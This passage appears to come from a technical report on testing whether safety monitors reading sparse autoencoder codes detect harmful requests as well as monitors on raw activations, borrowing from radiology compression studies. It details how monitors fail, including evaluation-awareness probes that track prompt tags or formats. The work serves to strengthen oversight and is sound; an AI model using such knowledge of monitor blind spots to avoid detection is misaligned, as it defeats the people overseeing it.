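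Google DeepMind's researchers quantified this trade-off in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They chose a threshold for detecting cyberattack requests by minimizing a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 on false alarms in ordinary traffic and 5 on misses. These weights apply to rates, and harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, a single miss therefore counts about 1,000 times as much as a single false alarm, even though the false-alarm rate has ten times the weight. An operator who sets a margin directly on rates should do this conversion to check that the relative weight of individual errors is reasonable.

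A compressed monitor can stay within the accepted margin of the raw monitor even if both perform poorly, so the operator also needs to set a minimum detection rate. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* set its minimum at 80% before examining performance at its chosen thresholds. None of its four test settings met that minimum at both the 5% and 10% false alarm budgets.

A single margin for all traffic is also not enough. Suppose two of the 100 harmful conversations each day are in Swahili, and the raw monitor catches both while the compressed monitor catches neither. If nothing else changes, the average loss is 2 points, which is within the 3-point margin even though the monitor has stopped working in Swahili. Averages can also hide losses on difficult findings in compressed scans. An operator can set separate margins for the groups where a miss would be most serious.

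### Field, enriched and stress sets

A field set contains traffic at its natural frequency, so it shows how many alarms reviewers will receive and what share will be genuine. However, 100,000 conversations from the invented service would include only about ten harmful ones, far too few to distinguish a 90% detection rate from an 85% one. The FDA recognizes that this problem may make field tests impractical for rare diseases.

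An enriched set adds harmful cases, which makes it much better for measuring detection but useless for measuring precision directly. In a set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless conversations, the raw monitor would catch 900 with about one false alarm, and the compressed monitor 850 with about two. Their precision would be 99.9% and 99.8%, so the difference that doubled the reviewers' work would almost vanish. To recover the real precision, the operator combines the detection rate $d$ and false alarm rate $f$ with the natural frequency $\pi$ of harmful conversations:

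$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

The value of $\pi$ has to come from outside the enriched set, and it may be hard to estimate when nobody knows how much misuse goes undetected.

The FDA warns that enrichment may change how radiologists read images if they notice that a study has unusually many sick patients. Probes don't have this problem because they score each conversation separately.

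A stress set contains hard cases that are likely to suffer from compression. For a monitor on sparse codes, good candidates are harmful requests in coded wording or in languages that were rare in the dictionary's training text, and long documents that contain a single harmful sentence. This list is an inference from how sparse autoencoders lose information. A stress set can reveal a weakness that an average would hide, but it provides little evidence of how often the weakness will matter.

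In the Gemini tests, a simple linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of attacks in very long prompts. If 2% of attacks came in very long prompts and the rest were short, the overall miss rate would be 15.4%, which would barely show that the probe fails on long prompts. The probe that the researchers selected for further work missed only 3.0% of the long attacks but 42.5% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

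The FDA recommends against enriching a test set with cases chosen by how the software performs on them. Such selection would bias a comparison between the raw and compressed monitors. The compressed monitor can only tie or do worse on harmful cases collected because the raw monitor caught them, and can only tie or do better on those the raw monitor missed. It is safer to choose stress cases by features of the text.

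The test cases must also be separate from the training cases, and splitting a file at random doesn't guarantee this. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* found that 207 of the 969 requests in a published test set also appeared in its training set. Even a separate test set becomes less reliable as developers tune their monitors against it. The FDA suggests that a company limit how many times it uses each case, log every access, and show developers only summary results.

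### Labels and harmless cases

Even a low rate of labelling errors can hide the difference between two monitors when harmful cases are rare. If labellers wrongly mark 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations as harmful, the invented service's field set will contain about 1,000 mislabelled conversations alongside its 100 harmful ones. Both monitors will correctly leave almost all of the mislabelled conversations unflagged, but these will be counted as misses. Their measured detection rates become about 8.3% and 7.9%, assuming their own errors are unrelated to the labellers'. The true difference of 5 points shrinks to 0.4, well within a 3-point margin. Random labelling errors therefore favour the compressed monitor by hiding its lower detection rate, so a second expert should check every harmful label.

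The operator needs harmful test cases from sources other than the raw monitor's alarms, such as user reports, investigations and cases written by experts. If reviewing those alarms is the only way the operator finds harmful conversations, the raw monitor has a detection rate of 100% by construction, and the test doesn't count any that only the compressed monitor catches. OpenAI's test set for GPT-5.6 combines borderline production traffic, cases from its investigations team and synthetic examples. Experts in biology and cybersecurity validated the set.

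In radiology, the FDA wants companies to report how many experts set the reference labels, their qualifications and instructions, and how the company resolved disagreements. Those experts should not also be readers in the study. A similar precaution for a monitor is to avoid labelling test cases with the classifier that produced the probe's training labels, since the probe may have learned that classifier's mistakes. Rewritten cases need new labels because rewriting may make a harmful request innocent. When the Gemini researchers had a model turn attacks into stories, they used another automated check to confirm that the answers were still harmful.

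Measuring how often the two monitors agree on ordinary traffic can reduce the need for labels. Some radiology studies similarly measure agreement between readings of original and compressed images. The agreement rate shows how much compression changes the alarms, but it doesn't show which monitor is right, and it can't reveal harmful conversations that both miss.

A test set also needs plenty of harmless cases, including some that resemble harmful ones. A sparse code could cause a false alarm on such a case if it keeps the entry for "cyberattack" but drops the weaker entries that mark the text as a history lesson. The Gemini test set included harmless security questions, such as how attackers had exploited a known software flaw in the 2017 Equifax breach. The selected probe raised false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary short requests, 6.7% of short security questions and 11.5% of longer security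 conversations. A test with only ordinary traffic would have missed the higher rates on security questions and conversations.

Harmless cases are easy to collect, but a strict threshold requires many of them. An operator needs about 3,000 independent harmless conversations just to set a threshold that limits false alarms to 0.1% with 95% confidence, according to the formula in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*.

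### Subgroups chosen before the results

The FDA's guidance calls for enough cases from important subgroups, such as lesions of different sizes or scans from different machines, to estimate performance in each. It requires a statistically significant result in a subgroup only if the company makes a claim about that subgroup. For a monitor, the natural subgroups are languages, conversation lengths, and formats such as chat, computer code and the output of software tools. Users with legitimate reasons to discuss the topic, such as security researchers, should have their own subgroup because many of the false alarms will involve them.

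The operator should name the subgroups before seeing any results. Someone who examines twenty subgroups afterwards will probably find one where the compressed monitor looks bad by chance, and someone who wants the monitor approved can leave out a subgroup where it performs poorly.

A high error rate in a small subgroup is only a warning. In the agent experiment described above, a comparison monitor that read text instead of activations raised false alarms on 14.3% of safe cases involving the workplace chat app Slack, compared with 2.7% of safe cases overall. Both percentages come from the same two false alarms, so the operator should collect more Slack cases before deciding whether Slack users face a serious problem.

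### When a monitor reads a surface cue

A monitor can do well on all these test sets without detecting what its task statement describes if a superficial feature of the cases predicts the correct label.

In 2026, a developer audited a probe meant to show whether a model believed it was being observed. The probe separated monitored from unmonitored contexts with an AUROC of 1.00. The two contexts differed by a tag in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. When the developer removed the tag, AUROC fell to 0.50, no better than guessing. Removing a random piece of text of the same length made little difference.

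The audit shows that the probe depended on the tag, but it doesn't quite show that the probe ignored the model's beliefs. The tag was also the cue meant to tell the model it was under observation, so removing it may have removed that belief too. Telling these explanations apart requires varying the cue and its meaning separately.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested probes that are supposed to detect whether a model recognizes a test. These probes usually learn to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user requests, so the format always matches the label. Devbunova trained such a probe on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then rewrote ordinary requests as multiple-choice questions and structured maths problems. The probe classified 94.5% of these rewritten requests as tests, but none of the conversational test questions. Rewriting ordinary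 requests in an academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than formality.

Careless edits could have hidden much of this effect. Some rewritten requests accidentally included answers. Before Devbunova removed these, the probe classified only 55 to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests. Devbunova also matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and ordinary requests, because the benchmark questions were originally about twice as long.

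Training on all four combinations of format and purpose reduced the error on rewritten requests from 94.5% to 7.2%. However, the conversational test questions all came from one dialogue dataset, so the new probe may partly have learned to recognize that dataset.

Comparing a probe with simple baselines is easier than rewriting the test cases, but less reliable. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.816 for a probe of this kind, against 0.584 for prompt length, 0.598 for the number of special characters and 0.517 for a random probe. The researchers concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features. However, *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) found that surface form largely separates the two classes in the same test data, because one consists of synthetic multiple-choice questions and the other of real user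 requests. A direction built to carry no information about evaluation still reproduced a substantial part of the published scores that Noël reanalysed, so length and special characters were evidently not the only cues available.

The wording of a probe's training prompts can matter as much as its test data. Noël built probes from 36 pairs of wordings around the same task text. Depending on the pair, the correlation between a model's size and its score could be strongly positive or strongly negative. Adding wordings made the comparison between models more reliable, while adding test items did little.

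Surface cues are a particular danger in comparisons of raw activations and sparse codes. A tag or a multiple-choice layout is a strong and common pattern, so the dictionary probably represents it well. Both monitors can then use it to score close to 1, even if the sparse code has lost the fainter signs of harmful content. The following edits, mostly adapted from these experiments, can expose the problem.

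| Edit to the test cases | What a monitor that detects the content should do |
|---|---|
| Remove the suspected cue but keep the harmful content | Still raise the alarm |
| Remove a random span of the same length | Respond about as it did to removing the cue |
| Add the cue to harmless cases | Raise few new alarms |
| Put harmless cases in the format of harmful ones, and the reverse | Follow the content, not the format |
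| Match the lengths of harmful and harmless cases | Perform about as well as before |
| Reword each case in several ways | Give similar results for each wording |

The operator should run both monitors on every edited set. If removing a cue lowers the compressed monitor's detection rate much more than the raw monitor's, the compressed monitor was probably relying on the cue to make up for content lost in compression.

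## Why good reconstruction does not show that a monitor still works

An operator may have dozens of sparse autoencoders to choose from, which differ in layer, dictionary size and number of active entries. Testing a monitor on each takes time, so people usually start with a fidelity score, which measures how closely a reconstruction matches the original. The score needs no labels or trained monitor and is a good way to catch an encoder that is badly trained or attached to the wrong layer, but it is weak evidence that any particular monitor still works.

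### Scores for compressed images

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between the original pixels $y_i$ and the decompressed pixels $\hat{y}_i$. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the same quantity on a logarithmic scale, relative to the largest value $M$ that a pixel can take:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2, \qquad \mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{M^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}.$$

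A higher PSNR means a smaller error. Suppose compression makes every pixel of an 8-bit image five levels too bright. The MSE is 25 and the PSNR is 34.2 decibels. Suppose instead that it erases a nodule, changing 100 pixels of a 512 by 512 image by 50 levels each and leaving the rest untouched. The MSE is 0.95 and the PSNR is 48.3 decibels, so the image without the nodule scores much better.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern. For two images or patches $x$ and $y$ with means $\mu$, standard deviations $\sigma$ and covariance $\sigma_{xy}$, it is

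$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)},$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that keep the division stable. Identical images score 1. Brightening every pixel equally changes only the means, so SSIM usually penalizes it less than a loss of pattern. Other software simulates human vision and expresses the error in just noticeable differences, where one unit is the smallest change a viewer can detect.

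The European Society of Radiology reported that MSE and PSNR do not correlate well with how images look or how well radiologists diagnose from them, and that SSIM seems more consistent with human vision. But it preferred PSNR to the compression ratio. A 2026 study of lung cancer screening, *Evaluating the impact of deep learning‐based image denoising on low‐dose CT*, still computes PSNR, SSIM and the square root of the MSE over whole images.

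Research on denoising, which cleans up grainy scans, shows that these scores can miss a difference in diagnostic value. *DEMIST* trained a denoiser for heart scans with an extra term that rewards preserving the features needed to detect defects. The denoiser had very similar error and SSIM to a method without that term, but its images gave significantly better defect detection. *Assessing the Impact of Deep Neural Network-Based Image Denoising* cites a case where a neural network had lower error than an alternative but did not make the signal any easier to detect.

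### Images that look unchanged

A more demanding approach is to ask people. The visually lossless threshold of an image is the highest compression ratio that viewers cannot detect.

Nam, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Development of an algorithm to automatically compress a CT image*, measured this threshold for 206 CT images of the chest and abdomen. Five radiologists flipped between the original and a compressed copy on one monitor and said whether they could tell them apart. The first copy was compressed 5 to 1. A procedure called QUEST set the next ratio after each answer and produced a threshold after 25 trials. The average threshold was 7.3 for abdominal images 4 mm thick and 6.3 for those 2 mm thick. For chest images, it was 9.2 at 3 mm and 7.1 at 2 mm. Thinner slices are noisier, so they tolerate less compression.

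The five radiologists agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The study used the median of their thresholds, so for a typical image, two of the five would probably have noticed a difference at the "lossless" ratio. PSNR was a decent substitute for the radiologists in this narrow setting. After calibration on half of the images, it predicted the median threshold on the other half with an average error of 0.73, compared with 0.58 for the team's own model.

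Flint (2012), in *Determining optimal medical image compression*, measured two thresholds on CT, MR and X-ray images using JPEG's quality setting, which runs from 100 (least compression) to 1 (most). Ten physicians comparing pairs of images could not reliably pick out the compressed one at settings of 50 or higher, which correspond to compression ratios of about 15 to 1 or lower. Eight physicians also scrolled through increasingly compressed versions of 40 images and marked where each became clinically compromised. The average setting they marked was 23, and none was above 44. So physicians noticed compression well before they thought it compromised the image clinically. Flint had a commercial interest in the result, having co-founded a company that makes image-sharing software.

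The two studies used different images, compression algorithms and displays. Nam and colleagues used a calibrated medical monitor, while Flint used ordinary computer screens. A visually lossless threshold therefore depends on the viewing conditions as well as the image.

Neither study measured diagnostic performance. Nam and colleagues wrote that their compression does not interfere with diagnosis, but they had asked the radiologists to look for any change in the image, not to find disease. Flint acknowledged that telling pathology from normal anatomy is "a fundamentally different task". Such thresholds may not guarantee diagnostic performance, as the European society warned for tasks that depend on low contrast, fine detail or texture. One possible reason is that Nam and colleagues fixed the contrast setting and did not allow magnification, whereas a radiologist at work can change both, and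 a loss that is invisible at one setting may matter at another. Visible damage is not a reliable guide either, since the large Canadian reader study found only a weak link between perceived degradation and accuracy.

### Scores for sparse autoencoders

The usual counterpart of MSE is the fraction of variance unexplained,

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert^2},$$

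where $x$ is the activation vector, $\hat{x}$ its reconstruction and $\bar{x}$ the average activation vector. An autoencoder that always returned the average would score 100%. Variance explained is one minus the FVU.

Researchers also replace the model's original activations with the reconstruction, let the model continue, and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which describes a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses this rise in prediction loss as its main score and FVU as a secondary one. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that variance explained ignores how reconstruction errors affect the model's performance. The rise in prediction loss measures those effects.

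Some papers report the "loss recovered", which compares splicing in the reconstruction with removing the activations altogether. This can make a poor reconstruction look excellent. If the loss is 2.5 with the original activations, 2.7 with the reconstruction and 10 with the activations removed, the reconstruction recovers 97% of the loss. But the 0.2 rise in loss means the model gives the correct next token about 18% less probability, on a geometric average.

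The 2026 research log *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* describes an autoencoder with eight active entries that explained 96.1% of the variance in a middle layer of Pythia-410M, a small open model, but splicing in its reconstructions raised prediction loss by 76.5%. Much of this rise may come from too little training. When the developer took a similar autoencoder for a smaller model and trained it five times as long, the rise in loss fell from 66% to 33%, while variance explained only went from 81% to 86%. Variance explained was therefore a poor indicator even of whether the autoencoder had finished training.

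Prediction loss can also miss errors that matter to a monitor, because it is averaged over mostly ordinary text. Suppose one token in 10,000 belongs to harmful content, and poor reconstruction doubles the loss on those tokens from 3 to 6. The average loss rises by 0.0003, which is too little to notice. The model may also predict text well without the distinction that the monitor relies on. For example, it can predict the next word of a chemistry answer without using any information about whether the user has bad intentions.

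### How 99.75% can hide a complete failure

Suppose the activations at one layer have a total variance of 100, summed over all directions. In one direction, harmless text has a variance of 0.25, so its standard deviation is 0.5. Harmful text has the same spread but averages 2 units higher, which is four standard deviations. A monitor that reads only this direction has an AUROC of

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{4}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.998,$$

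where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it detects 82% of harmful text.

Suppose a sparse code drops this direction, so that the reconstruction always has the average value along it. The code loses 0.25 of the 100 units of variance and still explains 99.75%. The monitor then gives every text the same score, and its AUROC falls to 0.5.

| What happens to the activations | Variance explained | AUROC | Detection at 0.1% false alarms |
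|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 0.998 | 82% |
| The code drops the monitor's direction | 99.75% | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| The code adds random error of variance 0.25 in that direction | 99.75% | 0.977 | 40% |
| The code drops unrelated directions with variance 30 | 70% | 0.998 | 82% |

The share of variance these codes explain does not predict whether the monitor still works. The code that explains the least, 70%, is the only usable one, and it does no harm to the monitor. Another code explains 99.75% of the variance but makes the monitor useless, and a third cuts its detection rate in half.

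If harmful text is rare, a code can score even better and still fail in the same way. Suppose one activation vector in 10,000 is harmful, and a code reproduces every vector perfectly except the harmful ones, which it shifts back by 2 units. The average squared error is 0.0001 × 2² = 0.0004, so the code explains 99.9996% of the variance, but the AUROC is again 0.5. Training minimizes the squared error, so it does almost nothing to make the autoencoder represent this shift.

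The example is deliberately severe. Real models probably represent harmful content in several directions, and a retrained probe can use any that the compression preserves. The code may also contain information that the reconstruction lacks. If two dictionary entries have the same decoder direction, but one activates on harmful text and the other on harmless text, the reconstructions can be identical while a probe on the code can still distinguish the two kinds of text. We therefore need experiments to learn how often real codes fail like the ones in the table.

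### Very large activations

In many models, one direction accounts for most of the variance. A few positions in the text, often the first token, produce enormous values in a few coordinates. Models use these massive activations to manage attention, the mechanism that combines information from different tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studied ten models and found that, in the middle layers, the direction with the most variance accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the total.

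Let $w_1$ be this direction's share of the variance. The overall score is then a weighted average:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{1} + (1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}.$$

$\mathrm{FVU}_1$ is the fraction of variance left unexplained in the dominant direction, and $\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}$ is the fraction left unexplained in all other directions. Autoencoders reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero, and the second term has a tiny weight. For Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the team's autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. The total-variance score therefore understated the content error by a factor of about 890.

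Published autoencoders have this problem to very different degrees. Delisle and Tan computed the ratio of content error to total error for several public collections. The median was between 1.02 and 1.05 for the original Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2, and 98.8 for Qwen Scope. Qwen Scope's training data excluded extreme activations. When Delisle and Tan removed roughly 0.8% of activations to imitate this, the ratio dropped to about 1.03. A variance score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which tokens it includes.

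Their remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training the autoencoder and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. This cut content error by 33.9% for Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8% to 4.9% for the other models. Another technique, rescaling the directions to more equal variance before training, cut Qwen's content error by 39.4% but raised its total error to 2.4 times the usual value. Someone choosing an autoencoder by total error would therefore have rejected this one, despite its lower content error.

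Even content error poorly predicted how well classifiers worked. Delisle and Tan trained probes on 20 selected dictionary entries to classify sentiment, news topics, product reviews and emotions. Removing the dominant direction changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model, including Qwen, where content error had fallen by a third. Removing it might help more with rarer or subtler content than with these common text-classification tasks.

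### What is left in the residual

If the residual were random noise, a monitor would lose a little accuracy everywhere without missing anything specific. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that the residual has a good deal of structure. They collected about 247,000 activation vectors from each of three open models and reconstructed them with public autoencoders. They fitted a linear map from the original vector $x$ to its residual $r$ on 150,000 vectors and tested it on the rest.

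The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in the residual, depending on the autoencoder. Predicting only the size of the residual was easier, with 70% to 95% of the variation explained. Shrinkage does not seem to be the main reason the residual was predictable. The autoencoders' reconstructions were about 10% too short, but if this explained the result, the predicted residual would have pointed in nearly the same direction as $x$, and the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.5.

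Engels and colleagues concluded that autoencoders mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces. If a code always dropped the invented monitor's direction, that direction would be such a subspace, and its residual would be perfectly predictable from $x$. The study didn't test whether the missing subspaces contain anything relevant to safety, so it makes this kind of failure plausible but doesn't show that it happens.

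A bigger dictionary only partly solves the problem. In the middle layers, the part of the residual that a linear map could not predict stayed about the same size as the dictionary grew, as long as the number of active entries was constant. Larger autoencoders also tended to reconstruct the same tokens poorly as smaller ones did. An operator could therefore run a small autoencoder to find texts that a large one will probably reconstruct badly, and consider them for the stress set.

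The dictionary's training text matters too. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared general-purpose Gemma Scope autoencoders with ones trained on clinical text. On clinical text, the general-purpose autoencoders left more linearly predictable structure in the residual, which suggests they missed patterns they could have learned.

### The same error, different losses

Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that reconstruction error and sparsity together do not determine what a probe can still read. Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be activation vectors, and let $y_i$ be the target value that a linear probe should predict from $x_i$. With a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights, training picks the weights $w$ that minimize

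$$\lambda\,\lVert w\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w\cdot x_i - y_i)^2.$$

We can measure how compression affects a probe by refitting the probe on the reconstructions and summing the squared changes in its $n$ predictions. Deshpande constructed two reconstructions of the same two-dimensional data, each with one active entry per example and a squared error of 0.25. By this measure, one reconstruction changed the predictions for the first of two targets by 0.037 and left those for the second unchanged, while the other did the reverse. Any score based only on total error and sparsity would be the same for both, but an operator who cares about only one target should strongly prefer the reconstruction that leaves that target's predictions unchanged.

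The paper also shows why squared error is such a bad guide to small directions. In a simplified setting, where a code keeps some directions whole and drops the rest, dropping a direction with variance $v$ adds $v$ to the squared error. It adds only

$$\left(\frac{v}{v+\lambda}\right)^2$$

to the average change in predictions, and this can never exceed 1. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the cost is 0.92 for the invented monitor's direction, with its variance of 0.25, and 0.999 for a direction with variance 30. A probe can read both almost equally well, but squared error treats the larger one as 120 times more important.

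Deshpande then trained autoencoders on GPT-2 small with an extra penalty for changing the predictions of refitted probes. Across three runs, this reduced the average change in predictions by 10.6% to 11.4% compared with ordinary training, and reconstruction error was also very slightly lower. With the new method, 67% to 69% of the targets tested did clearly better and 9% to 10% did clearly worse. These targets were random directions, not real monitoring tasks, and the experiment covered one layer of a small model.

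Good average results can hide losses on a specific task. Deshpande spliced the reconstructions back into GPT-2 and measured how far the model's predictions diverged from those it made without the splice, having set a non-inferiority margin of 1% for this divergence. On ordinary text, all three new autoencoders passed and even did better than the standard ones. On a separate task that required completing a sentence with the correct name, their accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower.

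Reconstruction error can also miss changes that weaken monitors reading only a few dictionary entries. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) notes that in a simple linear autoencoder, rotating the code and counter-rotating the decoder leaves every reconstruction unchanged. A probe on the whole code loses nothing, because it can undo the rotation. But suppose one entry separates harmful from harmless text by four standard deviations, and another is pure noise with the same spread. After a 45-degree rotation, each entry separates them by only 2.8 standard deviations, and the AUROC of a monitor reading a single entry falls from 0.998 to 0.977. This argument doesn't show that training sparse autoencoders causes such rotations.

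Researchers have therefore developed benchmarks that test the code itself. *SAEBench* (2025) found that larger dictionaries usually improve reconstruction but can make it harder to isolate a concept. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used artificial data, where the true concepts are known, and reproduced the gap between reconstruction and the quality of dictionary entries. One type of autoencoder improved its reconstructions by exploiting overlap between concepts without learning the concepts.

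These benchmarks cannot yet dependably replace fidelity scores. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited SAEBench and recommended against using two of its metrics. Even the most reliable metric, which trains probes on a few dictionary entries, did not reliably distinguish variants of the same design. An operator probably can't rely on a public leaderboard to choose between two similar dictionaries.

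### Whether the code supports the decision

When a monitor on sparse codes performs badly, the operator needs to know whether the information is missing from the codes or the monitor is using it poorly. *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (Li and Shen, 2026) separates these possibilities for a controller that decides whether a model should help with a request, refuse it or ask for clarification. An input is decision-sufficient if the best possible controller using it does as well as one given the full situation.

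The extra loss has three sources: information missing from the input, restricting the controller to simple rules, and imperfect training. In one test on Qwen2.5, the controller saw only whether each of 16 dictionary entries was active. The best achievable average loss was 0.338 with full information and 0.398 with the 16 entries. Restricting the controller to simple rules raised it to 0.444, and the trained controller reached 0.466. Nearly half of the extra loss came from missing information, and better training or a more flexible rule could not have removed that part.

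Li and Shen also had two people score responses from SmolLM2, a small open model, on safety, compliance with a written policy, usefulness, accuracy and overall quality. The controller received the policy and the on/off state of two entries. In 96 test situations, the best possible controller's loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.1166 higher than with full information. With a second, independently trained autoencoder, the gap was 0.1082. On an earlier sample of 80 situations, which included policy areas used to select the entries, the gaps were only about 0.035.

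In one pair of requests, one person asked for help with an accessible meeting and a referral, and another asked for fabricated supporting documents. Both requests came under the same policy and neither activated the two entries, so the controller had to treat them alike. Its best option was to refuse both, which gave an average loss of 0.3125. With full information, it could have helped the first person and refused the second, with a loss of 0.05.

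These gaps apply to a few selected entries reduced to on or off, not to a full sparse code with strengths. They shrank when the controller received more entries, and many disappeared in the tested situations. The study is most relevant to monitors built from a handful of readable entries. Such a monitor either raises an alarm or doesn't, so an operator can look for harmful and harmless cases that give it exactly the same input, which retraining cannot separate. This search is less informative for full codes, because almost every text has a unique list of strengths and a flexible enough classifier could memorize them.

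### What a more useful score would measure

The European society listed four properties that a quality score for compressed images should have. The score should generally rise with file size, work at reduced resolution, work on selected regions, and work after the image has been adjusted for viewing. Compression ratio has only the first property. Applying the list to activations is an inference, but the list fits the failures above well.

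The number of bits in the sparse code corresponds to file size. For the same activations and the same type of autoencoder, a score should generally improve as more entries become active. If it doesn't, the operator should suspect a training problem or a noisy score.

If a radiology quality test ignores resolution, a hospital might pass it by storing coarser images, which are easier to compress well. A monitor's input can also become coarser, for example when the operator pools a whole conversation into one vector or records only the last token. The operator should compare candidates at the resolution the monitor will use, and shouldn't pass a dictionary merely because someone discarded the difficult tokens before scoring it.

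A monitor may rescale each activation vector or reduce feature strengths to on or off. An error that is small before such an adjustment may be large after it, and the reconstruction's score can change dramatically, so the score should use the same scaling as the monitor. For one OpenAI dictionary for GPT-2, Delisle and Tan found that content error was 10.9 times total error in the original activations, but only 1.03 times after the rescaling that the dictionary was designed for.

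Measuring regions separately is the most important property for a monitor. The society explained that an image can pass on its overall score even though the region around a lesion fails, or fail even though every region of interest passes. For activations, a region can be a set of tokens. If a 2,000-token document contains a 20-token harmful sentence, and the reconstruction leaves 60% of the variance unexplained in that sentence and 10% elsewhere, then 10.5% is unexplained across the whole document, assuming equal variance throughout. The operator would have to score the harmful sentence separately to notice the problem.

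A region can also be a direction. If $w$ holds the weights of a good probe on raw activations, then

$$\mathrm{FVU}_w = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,[(w\cdot r)^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(w\cdot x)}$$

is the unexplained fraction along the direction the probe reads. It is 100% for the code that dropped the invented monitor's direction and 0% for the code that dropped the unrelated ones, which is a great improvement on 99.75% and 70% explained. But it is also 100% for the code that added random error, which left an AUROC of 0.977. To distinguish these two failures, the operator has to check whether the gap between the average harmful and harmless scores survives. The gap is still 2 units with the random error and zero when the direction is gone.

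A directional score can be too pessimistic, because a probe retrained on the code may find the same information elsewhere. It also takes more work than a fidelity score, because it requires labelled examples and a raw probe. However, it does not require a new probe for each candidate dictionary, so it is a reasonable way to narrow down a long list of candidates.

The society suggested setting pass marks by computing the score on images from completed diagnostic trials. An operator can do the same by fully testing monitors on a few dictionaries and checking which directional scores went with acceptable detection rates. The operator could then use the resulting pass mark only to choose which later candidates for the same task get a full test.

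## How reader studies test for lost accuracy, and how large they must be

Radiologists test a compression setting with a reader study, in which several of them diagnose cases from original and compressed images. The result depends partly on which radiologists and cases are included, so a good study has enough of both, and its statistical analysis accounts for the variation among radiologists and among cases.

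### Several readers and many cases

The standard design is the multi-reader, multi-case study. In its fully crossed form, every reader judges every case under every condition. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* reports that the FDA requires multi-reader, multi-case studies before a product goes on sale.

Readers usually wait weeks before seeing a case again, so that they do not remember their first answer. For example, *AI-Based Myocardial Segmentation and Attenuation Mapping Improved Detection of Myocardial Ischemia* (2026) tested whether a coloured overlay helps doctors read heart scans. Six readers each read all 119 cases twice, at least two weeks apart, for 6 × 119 × 2 = 1,428 readings. In the first session, three readers saw the overlay on the first half of the cases and the other three saw it on the second half. They swapped in the second session.

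Some readers are better than others, but this largely cancels out in a crossed study because each reader works under both conditions. Two other kinds of variation remain: compression may hurt one reader more than another, and it may obscure one case more than another. With $r$ readers and $c$ cases, the variance of the measured loss is

$$\frac{v_R}{r} + \frac{v_C}{c} + \frac{v_{RC}}{rc},$$

where $v_R$ is the variation in the loss between readers, $v_C$ the variation between cases, and $v_{RC}$ whatever is left. Adding cases shrinks the last two terms but not the first.

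Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, show how much the number of readers affects the number of cases needed. They used data from a study in which five radiologists looked for tears in the aorta on two kinds of MR images of 114 patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in AUROC, a new study would need 213 cases with five readers or 134 with eight. With three readers, even 2,000 cases would not be enough, partly because three people give a very poor estimate of how much readers differ.

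If the researchers wanted conclusions about only those five readers, 126 cases would be enough. Statisticians call this treating the readers as fixed, whereas treating them as random means using them as a sample of a wider population. For conclusions about readers in general, Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more. Many studies are near this minimum. *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis* describes a typical study as having 4 to 10 readers, with 25 to 100 diseased cases and as many healthy ones.

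### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

An ordinary significance test measures how surprising the data would be if compression made no difference. A small study rarely produces surprising data, even when the loss is large, so it is more likely than a large study to miss a real loss and report "no significant difference".

The European Society of Radiology advised calculating a study's power in advance and reporting a confidence interval for the loss. Power is the chance of detecting a loss of a given size, and the interval shows which losses are compatible with the data. In *SemanticFold* (2026), which compresses the sequence of vectors inside a language model, accuracy fell by 5.3 percentage points at one setting, with a 95% interval from a loss of 15.3 points to a gain of 4.3. The difference is not statistically significant, but the interval includes a loss of 15 points, which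 would be serious.

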